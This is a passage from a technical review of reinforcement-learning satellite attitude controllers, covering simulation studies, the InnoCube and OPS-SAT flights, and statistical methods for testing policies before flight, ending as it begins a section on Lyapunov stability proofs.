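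In Retagne's work at the German Aerospace Center, the SAC policy trained on varied masses could not sense the mass. It performed consistently between 150 and 500 kg, but below 150 kg its torques were too strong and the satellite oscillated around the target. On satellites of 1,000 to 5,000 kg, all heavier than any in training, it was 5.4 degrees off target after ten minutes and 5.0 degrees off after twenty. The policy therefore had more trouble with low masses inside the training range than with high masses outside it, as the stability condition suggests.

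Retagne, Dauer and Waxenegger-Wilfing (2024), in *Adaptive satellite attitude control for varying masses using deep reinforcement learning*, gave the policy a way to infer the mass. They stacked five observations, including the torques applied, into each input. If nothing else acts on the craft, one torque and the resulting change in rotation rate are enough to estimate the inertia about an axis:

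J ≈ τT/Δω

If both the inertia and a steady disturbance are unknown, the policy needs the responses to at least two different torques to tell them apart. This difficulty did not arise in the simulation, which had no aerodynamic, gravitational or solar disturbances.

The team trained SAC and PPO policies with and without stacking and compared them with a classical PID controller (a PD law plus an integral term) tuned for a mass of 300 kg. It ran each controller 1,000 times for ten minutes, with masses drawn uniformly between 10 and 1,000 kg. Settling time here is the time until the error falls below 15 degrees and stays there.

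| Controller | Mean final error, degrees | Standard deviation, degrees | Mean settling time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5.4 | 5.2 | 233 |
| SAC, stacked | 3.9 | 2.6 | 196 |
| PPO | 9.8 | 1.8 | 218 |
| PPO, stacked | 4.5 | 1.2 | 166 |
| PID | 6.8 | 16.8 | 229 |

The averages understate the failures at low mass, because only about one run in eleven used a satellite lighter than 100 kg. In that range, neither policy without stacking could control the satellite, and the PID controller also failed at low masses. On a 15 kg satellite, the SAC policy without stacking overshot, applied an equally strong torque the other way and overshot again, finishing 81 degrees off target. The stacked SAC policy started with a large torque, reduced it once the satellite had responded, and finished 3.4 degrees off.

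Retagne and colleagues attribute the oscillation to torques suited to satellites of about 200 kg. If inertia rises in proportion to mass, the same torque changes the rotation of a 15 kg satellite 13 times as much as that of a 200 kg one. The policies also acted only once every ten seconds, which left the satellite a long time to overshoot. The PID controller acted every second but still failed at low masses.

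This is good evidence that a controller benefits from inferring the mass, but weaker evidence for using a neural network to do it. An engineer could estimate the inertia from the same torques and responses and adjust the PID gains accordingly, but the study did not test such a controller. At 300 kg, where the PID gains were appropriate, the two controllers had similar final errors, 3.2 degrees for the stacked SAC policy and 4.2 for the PID controller. The PID controller's torque fell almost to zero at the target, while the SAC policy kept applying small torques and never let the satellite come fully to rest.

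Errors of 3 to 5 degrees are large for a simulation without disturbances. The reward may be partly responsible, because its highest bonus applied once the error was within about 11 degrees on every axis.

The result is also narrower than the range of masses suggests. Every run started at rest and required the same 180-degree turn, and Retagne's earlier policy had failed badly when the starting conditions changed. The mass stayed constant within each run, so the study did not test the jump in mass at the moment of capture. Retagne and colleagues leave varied starting conditions and mass changes during a run to later work.

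### Noise and tilted axes

Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2022) tested smaller errors in *Application of deep reinforcement learning for attitude control of a satellite*, using PPO instead of SAC. They simulated a 6 kg satellite with torques of up to 2 mN·m and trained policies under four conditions: an ideal simulator, noisy sensors, uncertain inertia, and both noisy sensors and uncertain inertia. They repeated the training ten times for each condition and tested every policy under all four, with 1,000 runs each.

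Policies trained in the ideal simulator pointed about as well on satellites with inertia errors, and training with uncertain inertia brought no clear benefit. But the errors were mild. The researchers kept the moments about the body axes fixed and added random cross-terms, as if half a kilogram had moved inside the satellite. This typically tilts the axes about which the satellite spins freely by up to about 4 degrees. It is a realistic test of a loose component or shifting propellant, but much easier than a hundredfold change in mass.

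Sensor noise had a larger effect, raising the median final error of the policies from the ideal simulator from 0.12 to 1.64 degrees. The study gives a standard deviation of about 0.004 degrees, presumably per second, for the gyroscope. Integrated over a 100-second run, noise of that size would shift the calculated attitude by only about 0.01 degrees, which doesn't easily explain the increase. Either the policies amplified the noise strongly, or the simulated noise was larger than stated. If the figure were in radians per second, the calculated attitude would be off by nearly a degree.

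Policies trained with the noise pointed less accurately than those trained in the ideal simulator, whether tested with noise or without it, and their quality varied more between training runs. Loettgen and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of the Markov property, which holds when the current input contains everything relevant about the past. A single noisy reading doesn't, because earlier readings would help average out the noise, and these policies didn't receive them. The researchers also blame a mismatch in the reward, which used the true attitude while the policy received the noisy one.

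The first explanation is convincing, but the mismatch is common in simulated training and isn't necessarily harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained a SAC policy with random gyroscope noise of 0.1 degrees per second, and it kept its antenna within 10 degrees of the target almost all the time, though this is a far looser standard. The Glasgow results show that a team should compare a policy trained with noise to one trained without it before assuming that randomisation has helped, but they don't show that training with noise is generally a mistake.

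### Preparing a policy for InnoCube

The InnoCube flights are the most detailed test of a learned attitude controller on a real satellite. Djebko and colleagues used a variant of PPO, so the results don't apply directly to SAC, but the hardware would have caused the same difficulties for any policy.

The team based most of its training ranges on measurements. In training, it varied the satellite's inertia about each axis by 15 per cent. The final estimate of the inertia, which drew on flight telemetry, differed from the design model by at most 2.5 per cent.

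To measure sensor noise, the team put a ground copy of the electronics in a vacuum chamber, cooled it, switched off the pumps and cooling units to avoid interference, and recorded the sensors as they warmed up. They split the recordings into 60-second segments, then estimated the bias from the spread of the segment averages and the random noise from the variation within segments. The simulator drew a new bias for every episode and new noise at every step, with both spreads enlarged by a fifth. The gyroscope's bias was typically five to seven times as large on the long axis as on the other two.

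The policy's two stacked states gave it some ability to infer the satellite's response, like the stacked SAC policies, although from a shorter history.

The team trained the networks in two stages. In the first, a base policy learned to turn a satellite whose inertia and orbit varied, together with a second network that learned to control the wheel speeds using the magnetorquers. In the second, the team trained the wheel network further for use on its own. The satellite then started with a rotation of up to 5 degrees per second about each axis, and its magnetic compensation could be wrong by up to 25 per cent, up from 10 per cent in the first stage.

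### The first manoeuvre and the wheel faults

On 30 October 2025, the base policy turned InnoCube to a commanded attitude during a pass over the ground station. The satellite started 149 degrees off target, rotating at about 2.9 degrees per second. After 114 seconds, the error about every axis fell below 1 degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds, which is the team's definition of settling.

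The policy did this with much less wheel torque than it had in training, because the operators had limited the torque to about 0.3 mN·m, a seventh of the wheels' maximum, as a precaution. The team then used the further-trained policy for the December experiments.

The simulator also did not include the wheels' start-up delays. After being switched on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds, and the three wheels did not start together. In a manoeuvre on 13 December, the wheel on the long axis started first, then the other two one at a time. The satellite was initially rotating at 6.2 degrees per second about its long axis, slightly above the range of starting rates in training, but it still settled in 58 seconds.

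A dead time at the start is less harmful than a constant delay of the same length. The satellite coasts until the wheels respond, so the controller only starts from a different state, which is probably within the range covered in training. A constant delay of 20 seconds would make every later torque wrong and far exceed what InnoCube's PD law could tolerate.

Wheel failures are harder to handle near the target. InnoCube's wheels measure and control their speed unreliably between −350 and 350 revolutions per minute. On 8 December, one wheel did not respond to the policy's commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed, twice in a row. The satellite could not hold its attitude accurately during this time and took 132 seconds to settle. On another occasion, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump was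 a measurement error.

This range is hard to avoid when the satellite comes to rest, because each wheel then holds only the momentum it absorbed from the satellite's initial rotation, its own starting momentum, and whatever disturbances have added. Absorbing an initial rotation of 2 degrees per second about a broad axis leaves the wheel at about 250 revolutions per minute, well inside the unreliable range. The original plan was to use the magnetorquers to keep the wheels near 500 revolutions per minute. Reaching that speed takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), but early tests had to fit into passes of about 12 minutes, and later experiments could last only 15 minutes.

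The satellite was also more magnetic than expected. The team had planned to cancel its magnetic moment with two sets of magnetorquers, but this would have required running both copies of the attitude control computer at once, so they dropped the plan for safety reasons. A single set leaves about 24 per cent of the largest component uncancelled, which is just inside the 25 per cent range of the second training stage and well outside the 10 per cent range of the first.

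The team chose not to add these wheel faults to the simulator and retrain the policy, because they wanted to test whether a policy could handle conditions it had never encountered.

### Orbit and simulation compared

In December, the team flew two lists of manoeuvres and repeated them in the simulator with the initial attitudes and rotation rates from the flight data. The table gives the settling times in seconds.

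| Manoeuvre | 17 December, orbit | 17 December, simulated | 15 December, orbit | 15 December, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 14 | 98 | 26 |
| 2 | 92 | 38 | 78 | 96 |
| 3 | 66 | 38 | 102 | 48 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | 52 | 38 |
| 5 | 96 | 38 | 124 | 50 |
| 6 | 74 | 38 | 66 | 44 |
| 7 | 44 | 36 | – | – |

On 15 December, settling took an average of 87 seconds in orbit and 50 in simulation. On 17 December, it took an average of 66 seconds in orbit and 34 in simulation. Only one of the 13 manoeuvres was faster in orbit.

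Manoeuvres 2 to 7 on 17 December all had the same command, a 120-degree turn starting almost at rest. Their simulated times differed by only 2 seconds, but their times in orbit ranged from 44 to 96 seconds. An error in the inertia would have slowed all six turns by a similar amount, so intermittent wheel faults at low speed fit the pattern better. Djebko and colleagues did not add these faults to the simulator and repeat the runs to test this.

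Accuracy after settling was much closer to the simulation. On 17 December, the largest error about any axis was 0.91 degrees in orbit and 0.87 in simulation. On 15 December, the figures were 0.88 and 0.97. The policy met its 1-degree goal in all 13 manoeuvres, but 13 are too few to put a tight limit on the failure rate. The steady periods lasted only 24 to 100 seconds before the next manoeuvre began. All these errors are based on attitude calculated from the gyroscopes alone.

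Before every manoeuvre except the first, the software replaced the calculated attitude with the chosen starting value. This is a sensible way to test many turns in 15 minutes, but it does not show how the policy handles the jumps and gaps that an absolute attitude sensor can produce.

### The comparison with InnoCube's PD law

The satellite's PD controller flew the same two lists of manoeuvres and met the 1-degree criterion in three of seven on the first list and two of six on the second. To count every manoeuvre as settled, the team had to relax the limit to 1.8 degrees for the first list and 2.0 degrees for the second. In three of the five manoeuvres that met the 1-degree criterion, the error later rose above 1 degree again.

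The learned policy was clearly more accurate, but the PD law had not been designed for this task. InnoCube's main mission needed an accuracy of about 17 degrees for laser ranging and about 90 degrees for its satellite-navigation antennas. An engineer had tuned the gains by hand in a similar simulator, without aiming for high performance, and nobody adjusted them after launch. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the PD flights only as a reference.

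In the three manoeuvres from the first list that met the criterion, the PD law settled in 66 to 74 seconds, within the learned policy's range of 44 to 96, and its commands were smoother than the policy's. A fair comparison would use a PD law tuned for 1-degree pointing, probably with an integral term and a correction for the wheels' minimum torque. The team did not publish simulations of the PD flights, so it is unclear how much of the PD law's error came from its design and how much from the wheel faults.

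### A slow data bus on OPS-SAT

An earlier attempt to fly a learned controller never got as far as testing the learning. In 2022, Airbus prepared an experiment for OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which the European Space Agency (ESA) let outside teams run software. Airbus' *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) describes a small neural network that adjusts the output of a classical controller. The network was to learn in orbit by evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of the network and builds on the best ones.

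The team planned to add one function at a time, first reading the sensors, then sending commands, then closing the loop with the classical controller, and finally adding the network. Only the first two stages flew. Reading the attitude should have taken less than half a second. In a three-hour test, Airbus found that 17 per cent of the readings took more than 2 seconds, the slowest took 13.35 seconds, and 13 per cent failed. The data bus did not work for the last hour.

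A control loop as fast as InnoCube's could not work with delays of 10 seconds. Frozen attitude readings were an additional problem for the Airbus software, which converted torques into wheel speeds by adding them up over time. If a reading froze, the controller would repeat its last torque and the wheel speed would keep changing. The team changed the software to command zero torque whenever a new reading was missing. In simulation, this greatly reduced errors that had exceeded 2 degrees.

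In the second stage, the team sent a fixed sequence of wheel speeds without feedback to check that the satellite turned as expected. The rotation about the first axis appeared to go the wrong way. Data for the second axis were missing, the turn about the third was barely visible, and the satellite's rotation rate drifted for unknown reasons. The team planned another test to find out whether the first rotation was really reversed.

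A reversed sign turns a stabilising torque into a destabilising one, and domain randomisation is the wrong remedy. The ground model had no reaction wheels attached, so it could not have revealed the error. File-system and ground-station problems used up the remaining time, and Airbus removed the learning stage from the project. A separate project recorded by ESA also trained a network to command OPS-SAT's wheels, using camera images to keep a target in view. It tested the network in a simulator and on the satellite's engineering model.

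### Free-flying robots on the space station

Five months before the InnoCube flight, a learned policy controlled Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves with fans, inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, trained the policy with PPO to control both the robot's position and its attitude. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) describe how the network replaced the robot's standard controller. They trained it with curriculum learning, in which the tasks become harder step by step. On 27 May 2025, the robot left its dock, manoeuvred and docked again within five minutes, according to The Debrief's *US Navy Scientists Teach Zero-Gravity Robot to Fly in Space*.

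The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory considers this the first use of reinforcement learning to control a robot in space. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) makes a similar claim for InnoCube. Both claims can be true if Würzburg's covers only satellites. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) reports a separate test in which machine-learning control guided an Astrobee through the station.

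The Astrobee flights show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real robot in weightlessness. But the station's air slows a moving robot and gives its fans something to push against, and astronauts are nearby if something goes wrong. A satellite has none of these advantages, and its wheels can reach the limit of the momentum they can store. The Naval Research Laboratory and the InnoCube team both used PPO, so their flights don't show how a policy trained with SAC would behave on a real spacecraft.

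## Simulation campaigns and hardware tests

Before launch, engineers can test a policy thousands of times in simulation but only a few times on hardware, so they have to estimate its failure rate from the simulations and use the hardware tests to check the simulator. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes such a campaign for a neural network that later flew on a small satellite. The team ran thousands of tests on a textbook model, moved on to a more detailed simulator, and then ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's attitude-control electronics connected.

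### What counts as a pass

A campaign needs limits that the team fixes before the first run. Six measurements cover most of the failures described so far:

- *Settling time*, until the pointing error falls below its limit and stays there for the rest of the run.
- *Steady error*, both the mean and the largest true error after settling.
- *Peak rate*, the fastest rotation during the run.
- *Time at the torque limit*, counted separately before and after settling.
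- *Stored wheel momentum*, both its highest value and its value at the end.
- *Late behaviour*, meaning the same measurements repeated many settling times later.

Teams often skip tests that run longer than the training episodes. Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the real-time attitude control*, used PPO to train policies for UPMSat-2, a 50 kg satellite from Madrid that controls its attitude with magnetorquers alone. The satellite had to spin at 0.1 radians per second about one axis and not at all about the other two. Training episodes lasted 8,000 seconds, but the team tested for 30,000. The first policy brought the spin to the commanded rate after about 4,500 seconds and then let it keep rising. The second reached the right rate about all three axes but lost the spin rate after about 10,000 seconds, a failure that a test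 as long as a training episode would have missed. The third held its rates until the end of the test.

Average reward is not on the list because a policy can raise it without pointing any better. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a SAC policy with a reward that has this weakness. At each step the policy earns up to 1 point for a small error and 9 more within 0.25 degrees of the target, and it loses 1 point unless the error has shrunk since the previous step. A craft at rest exactly on target earns 9 points per step because its error cannot shrink. A craft that swings slowly back and forth within 0.25 degrees is approaching the target half the time, so it averages about 9.5. This doesn't mean their policy learned to swing, but a high average reward could not rule it out.

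Averages also hide rare failures, such as the occasional oscillation of the early InnoCube policy. Designers change the reward as they work, as the Madrid team did for its third policy. The old and new scores are then not comparable, though settling times in seconds still are.

### How many runs

In Monte Carlo testing, the simulator picks random values for the uncertain quantities, including the initial wheel speeds, for each run, as in domain randomisation. It then runs the finished policy and checks the result against the pass criteria. The share of failed runs estimates the probability of failure under those conditions.

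Often no run fails, and the estimate is zero. That doesn't make the true probability p zero. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
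|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A single success is weak evidence, since a policy that fails 19 times in 20 would still succeed one time in 20. The converged run in the Delft study is a single success of this kind. InnoCube's policy completed 13 manoeuvres in December, which is still compatible with a failure rate of one in five. To bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so 2,995 runs without a failure. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives a quick approximation of this number. Some statisticians use 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 24 runs without a failure from 12 to 14 per cent.

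Spacecraft and launcher engineers use the same arithmetic in reverse, calculating the number of runs from a required success rate and confidence level. A typical launcher requirement is 99.73 per cent success, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean, shown with 90 per cent confidence. Meeting it takes 852 runs if none may fail, or 2,000 runs if two may fail. The larger campaign is less likely to reject a good design. A vehicle with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 43 per cent chance of completing 852 runs without a failure, but a 68 per cent chance of failing at most twice in 2,000.

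The bound also applies to measurements. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.1 per cent of future runs will exceed the largest steady error seen in 2,995 runs, whatever the shape of the distribution. This makes the worst run more useful than the standard deviation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, a team at the Italian company Argotec trained controllers for the small satellite ArgoMoon with a custom version of PPO, simulated each one 10,000 times, and plotted the worst error at each moment alongside the mean. With all three wheels working, even the worst error fell below 0.57 degrees within 100 seconds.

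### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes independent runs. InnoCube's 13 manoeuvres took place in two experiments, and those in the same experiment shared the same temperature, gyroscope bias and wheel condition. If these conditions decide whether the policy fails, the 13 manoeuvres count as two independent trials, and the bound rises from 21 to 78 per cent.

A wrong simulator is a worse problem, because the bound applies only to the simulated satellite under the simulated conditions, however many runs are made. All of Argotec's runs started with the wheels at rest. Each wheel can store about 13 mN·m·s of angular momentum, based on the top speed and wheel inertia that the team lists, and the commanded torque of 2 mN·m brings it from rest to that limit in under seven seconds. A fast 180-degree turn would therefore use the wheel's whole capacity. If earlier manoeuvres had left the wheel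 at half its capacity, the satellite could turn only half as fast in one direction. None of the 10,000 runs tested this case, although it would be routine in orbit.

Choosing the best of several policies on the same tests also weakens the result. Suppose ten policies each fail in 2.95 per cent of flights. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 runs without a failure, but if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one policy passes is 40 per cent. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new random draws, as Fabisch and colleagues did for their re-entry vehicle. Alternatively, the team can divide the 5 per cent by the number of candidates, which for ten policies raises the 2,995 runs to 5,296. Argotec avoided the problem because it chose its policies by training reward, before the test runs.

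Once a team retrains a policy because of a failed run, that run is part of the design process, just as it would be if the team had used it to choose between policies. The new policy then needs to be tested on a new set of randomly drawn conditions.

### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a rare failure, so *falsification* replaces the random draw with an optimiser. The engineer turns a pass criterion into a margin that is negative when the policy fails, for example 1 degree minus the largest error after settling. The optimiser then varies the starting state and the spacecraft's parameters to make the margin as small as possible.

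Retagne and colleagues' SAC policy without stacked observations failed on a 15 kg satellite, but only about one run in a hundred used a satellite lighter than 20 kg. A search that kept lowering the mass as long as the error grew would reach this region quickly. If the policy succeeds at 200 kg and there is a single boundary between success and failure, halving the interval from 15 to 200 kg seven times locates that boundary to within 1.5 kg. With a dozen uncertain quantities instead of one, the search is harder, and the optimiser may settle on a mild weakness and miss a severe one.

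Falsification may find failures that would practically never happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely one. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system, where the failure is a near mid-air collision, conventionally an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A second reinforcement learner, called the solver, controls the environment:

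1. At each time step, the solver chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the other pilot's movements.
2. The simulator advances one step with the system under test in control.
3. The solver receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbances it chose.
4. If the run ends without a failure, the solver pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

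Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in failure. Suppose a satellite loses its target either after ten successive gyroscope errors of two standard deviations or after a single error of five. With normally distributed noise, the logarithms of the two densities differ by 20 − 12.5 = 7.5, so the single error is about 1,800 times as likely and an engineer would fix that weakness first.

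*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box, so the method works with both neural networks and commercial software. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the solver chooses only the seed of the simulator's random number generator, which is enough when a simulator offers no other access. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses disturbances to the controller's camera images. The most useful extension for satellites may be Lee's differential version, which searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. A team could use it to compare a SAC policy with a PD law, or a policy before and after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues applied stress testing to their satellite controller on the textbook model, where each run takes little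 compute.

Neither kind of search gives a failure rate, because the runs are no longer a fair sample. *Importance sampling* makes rare failures common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a policy fails whenever the gyroscope bias exceeds 0.4 degrees per second, and the bias is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true failure probability is about 1 in 32,000. To estimate it to within 10 per cent (one standard error), ordinary Monte Carlo testing needs about 3.2 million runs. If the engineer instead draws biases from a distribution centred on 0.4, half the runs fail. Each failure then counts with the weight

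w = (probability density under the real distribution) / (density under the shifted one)

which is about 0.0003 for a bias of exactly 0.4. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate, and about 450 runs give the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the policy also fails below −0.4 degrees per second, the shifted distribution almost never produces such a bias, and the estimate is half the true value with no sign that anything is missing. A sensible approach is to find the failure regions with a directed search, then sample around all of them.

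### Tests on the flight processor

A processor-in-the-loop test runs the policy on the flight computer while a separate machine simulates the satellite. It can reveal coding errors, wrong units, missed deadlines and messages that arrive out of order. Recorded sensor data can't replace the simulation because they don't respond to the policy's commands.

Space-grade processors are usually older and slower than ordinary ones, so *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) timed several learned controllers on them. The Madrid team compiled its PPO policy for a 168 MHz microcontroller similar to the one planned for its next satellite. The policy had 100 milliseconds to choose its commands in each two-second cycle. The longest times measured over thousands of calls averaged 9.72 milliseconds. A program that adds up the time along the longest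 theoretical path through the code gave 73.9 milliseconds. Both times meet the deadline, but only the theoretical one is a safe limit. In a control loop with 20-millisecond steps, like the one in the Delft simulations, the measured time would take up about half of each step, and the theoretical time would be nearly four times the length of a step.

On the microcontroller, the policy behaved much as it had in simulation. But the simulation tests of the final policy had used the same starting rotation and attitude as its training, so they are little evidence of how it performs from other starts. After settling, the satellite's spin rate was off by 7.6 per cent of the commanded value on average, although Pérez-Muñoz and colleagues had defined settling as staying within a 5 per cent band. They accept the variation because this satellite's spin varies naturally under magnetic control.

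The ten processor tests by Hobbs and colleagues exposed two faults. The network sent new commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and the calculation of the commanded attitude contained an error. Ten tests without a failure would still have left an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate. The tests were valuable because they exposed errors that would have affected every flight.

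### Tests with flight electronics and wheels

A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the real control electronics, and often the wheels and sensors. It can reveal delays, reversed signs, commands too small for a wheel to follow, and differences between commanded and actual torque. The satellite's rotation is usually still simulated, so the test does not reveal errors in the assumed inertia.

Argotec connected ArgoMoon's on-board computer and attitude-control unit to a real-time simulator and ran tens of experiments with its PPO policies, one for normal operation and nine for a failed wheel. The policies brought the simulated satellite to its target regions. The team attributes this to the random delays of 0.5 to 1 second that it added during training. That is plausible, but the team reports no hardware runs of a policy trained without the delays. Each experiment stopped as soon as the satellite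 reached the target or met another exit condition, so the tests checked the turn but not whether the policy would hold its target for an hour. They would have missed a slow drift like the one in Madrid.

Several of the published simulation times for the failed-wheel policies are longer than the run itself, such as 1,368 seconds in an 800-second run. The times would fit if they were counts of half-second control steps, in which case that policy took about 684 seconds.

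Hobbs and colleagues compared their ground tests with the flight and found that the attitudes differed by less than 5 degrees most of the time. The largest differences occurred while the satellite was settling after big turns. They made the comparison after the flight, using the starting conditions from orbit, so it supports the simulator's dynamics more than its ability to predict a flight in advance. Their network chose target attitudes and left the wheel torques to the satellite's own controller, and they do not name the algorithm used to train it. The result is encouraging for that arrangement but is little evidence about a SAC policy that commands torque directly.

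### Air bearings and robot arms

On an air bearing, a mock-up satellite floats on a thin cushion of compressed air and turns almost without friction. This is the only common ground test in which real wheels turn a real body, so it can expose errors in the simulated inertia, wheel torque and vibration that other tests miss.

Gravity limits the accuracy of air-bearing tests. If the centre of mass of a 1 kg mock-up lies 0.1 mm from the pivot, gravity produces a torque of up to 1 mN·m, over 50 times the magnetic disturbance on InnoCube. A policy may therefore fail on the bearing but work in orbit, and small steady errors are hard to interpret. Most bearings also allow only limited tilt, so engineers can't use them to test a 180-degree turn about every axis.

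In the doctoral thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control* (City St George's, University of London), Tammam (2025) tested two learned controllers running inside a 10 cm mock-up with three wheels, on a bearing with 30 degrees of tilt. One controller used TD3, and the other used hierarchical actor-critic, in which an upper network sets intermediate goals for a lower one. Both networks were trained with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. The TD3 controller reduced a yaw error of nearly 70 degrees to within 7.5 degrees in about 25 seconds, and the hierarchical controller reduced a 60-degree yaw error to below 5 degrees. Both controllers commanded saturated, rapidly changing torques at first. A PID controller finished within half a degree of the target in simulation but left the mock-up tumbling.

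Tammam concludes that the learned controllers cope better with differences between simulation and hardware. The evidence is weak, because the PID gains were hand-tuned in simulation and the plots show only one run per controller. The test itself may also have been faulty. The thesis lists each wheel's inertia as 6.34 × 10⁻⁴ kg·m², about 33 times the 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m² calculated from the listed masses and radii. The mock-up converts torque commands into wheel speeds by dividing by this inertia. If its software used the larger figure, the wheels delivered only about 3 per cent of each commanded torque. That would be consistent with the slow response, since the full 1 mN·m could have turned the mock-up 70 degrees from rest and stopped it in about 3 seconds. Commanding a known torque on one wheel and measuring the mock-up's acceleration would show whether the wheels delivered the commanded torque.

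For docking, Tammam used two industrial robot arms on a rail, one carrying a half-scale model of the target spacecraft. The tests compared TD3 with a distributional method, UA-IQN, which estimates the whole spread of future rewards and avoids actions with uncertain outcomes. Both had completed 100 simulated dockings. On the arms, each flew two approaches:

| Controller and starting distance | Time to dock, seconds | Sideways errors, cm |
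|---|---|---|
| TD3, 5 m | 110 | 1.7 and 0.7 |
| UA-IQN, 5 m | 500 | 1.6 and 0.7 |
| TD3, 2.5 m | 70 | 0.2 and 2.5 |
| UA-IQN, 2.5 m | 350 | 1.3 and 1.1 |

All final attitude errors were below 1 degree. Tammam describes the position accuracy as better than a centimetre, but every approach had at least one larger position error. For TD3, the largest sideways error in 100 simulated dockings was 1.2 cm, and both hardware approaches exceeded it. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are good evidence that the simulator underestimated this controller's errors. UA-IQN stayed within its simulated range.

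A computer calculated how the spacecraft would move under the policy's forces and torques, and the arms reproduced that motion. The tests therefore covered camera tracking, noise and delay but not thrusters or wheels. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) similarly used drones to imitate spacecraft motion.

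### A plan for one SAC policy

Yang and Ben-Larbi's SAC policy is a suitable subject for a worked plan. In the first phase of training, it learned to turn a spacecraft with an inertia of 50 to 70 kg·m² to a target up to 180 degrees away, using up to 2 N·m about each axis. Episodes lasted 100 seconds, started almost at rest and always used the same inertia. The simulator applies torques directly, without reaction wheels that can saturate, so the first step is to add wheels, each with an assumed capacity of 10 N·m·s.

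The team then requires the policy to settle to within 0.25 degrees in 100 seconds and never turn the craft faster than 6 degrees per second about any axis. The rate limit leaves a margin, because a wheel would saturate at 8 degrees per second about the axis with the largest moment of inertia.

| Failure | Test that exposes it | Result that fails the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 10,000-second runs with a steady torque and a gyroscope bias | True error above 0.25 degrees at any time after settling |
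| Saturation | Large turns from mirror-image starts, with wheels empty and half full | Full torque after settling, or for more than 8 seconds per axis during the turn |
| Small region of attraction | 2,995 random starts, then a directed search | Any start from which the craft does not settle |

To test for drift, the team applies a constant torque of 0.0005 N·m about each axis in both directions, which is severe for a craft of this size in low orbit. Over 10,000 seconds, this adds 5 N·m·s of momentum to a wheel, half its capacity, so the team can also use these runs to check whether stored momentum becomes a problem. The policy receives attitude from a simulated star tracker, but the team scores it on the true attitude.

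The 8-second limit for saturation comes from the rate limit. At full torque, the craft takes 3.7 seconds to reach 6 degrees per second about its axis of greatest inertia and another 3.7 seconds to stop, so a single turn needs no more time at full torque. The half-full wheels matter because the policy's inputs do not include wheel speed, and a half-full wheel can add only about 4 degrees per second to the craft's rotation in one direction before reaching its maximum speed.

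To estimate the region of attraction, the simulator draws the rotation axis evenly from all directions, the angle from 0 to 180 degrees, the starting rate up to 3 degrees per second about each axis, and the inertia within 15 per cent of its design value. These starts go well beyond the near-standstill starts used in training, so failures are likely to appear here first. Even if one start in 10,000 leads to failure, there is a 74 per cent chance that all 2,995 runs will miss it. The team therefore starts a falsification search from the ten runs that took longest to settle. If the search finds a failure, the team halves the line between that start and a successful one ten times, which locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them.

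Hardware tests come last. The processor has to deliver each command well within the 0.1-second step. The team then calibrates the wheels one at a time, in both directions, and tests about ten turns with the real electronics, continuing each test for an hour after the craft has settled. It repeats every hardware test in simulation from the same initial state. If the hardware settling times or errors fall outside the simulated range, the team corrects the simulator and repeats the 2,995 simulated runs with new random draws.

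No number of random runs can cover every starting state. As an alternative, Evans and Armellin (2026) assess a controller without sampling in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*.

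## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function can prove stability for every starting state in a region. For a PD law, an engineer can write the function down and check it by hand. Engineers have no such formula for a trained network, so researchers usually train a second network to serve as the function, then run a program that checks it at every state in the region. They have done this for pendulums, drones and a docking spacecraft, mostly with few state variables and often in small regions.

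### What has to be proved

An on-board computer updates the torque in steps. If the state is x and the policy is π, the state one step later is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where f describes the spacecraft's motion. The function V has to meet three conditions in a stated region around the target:

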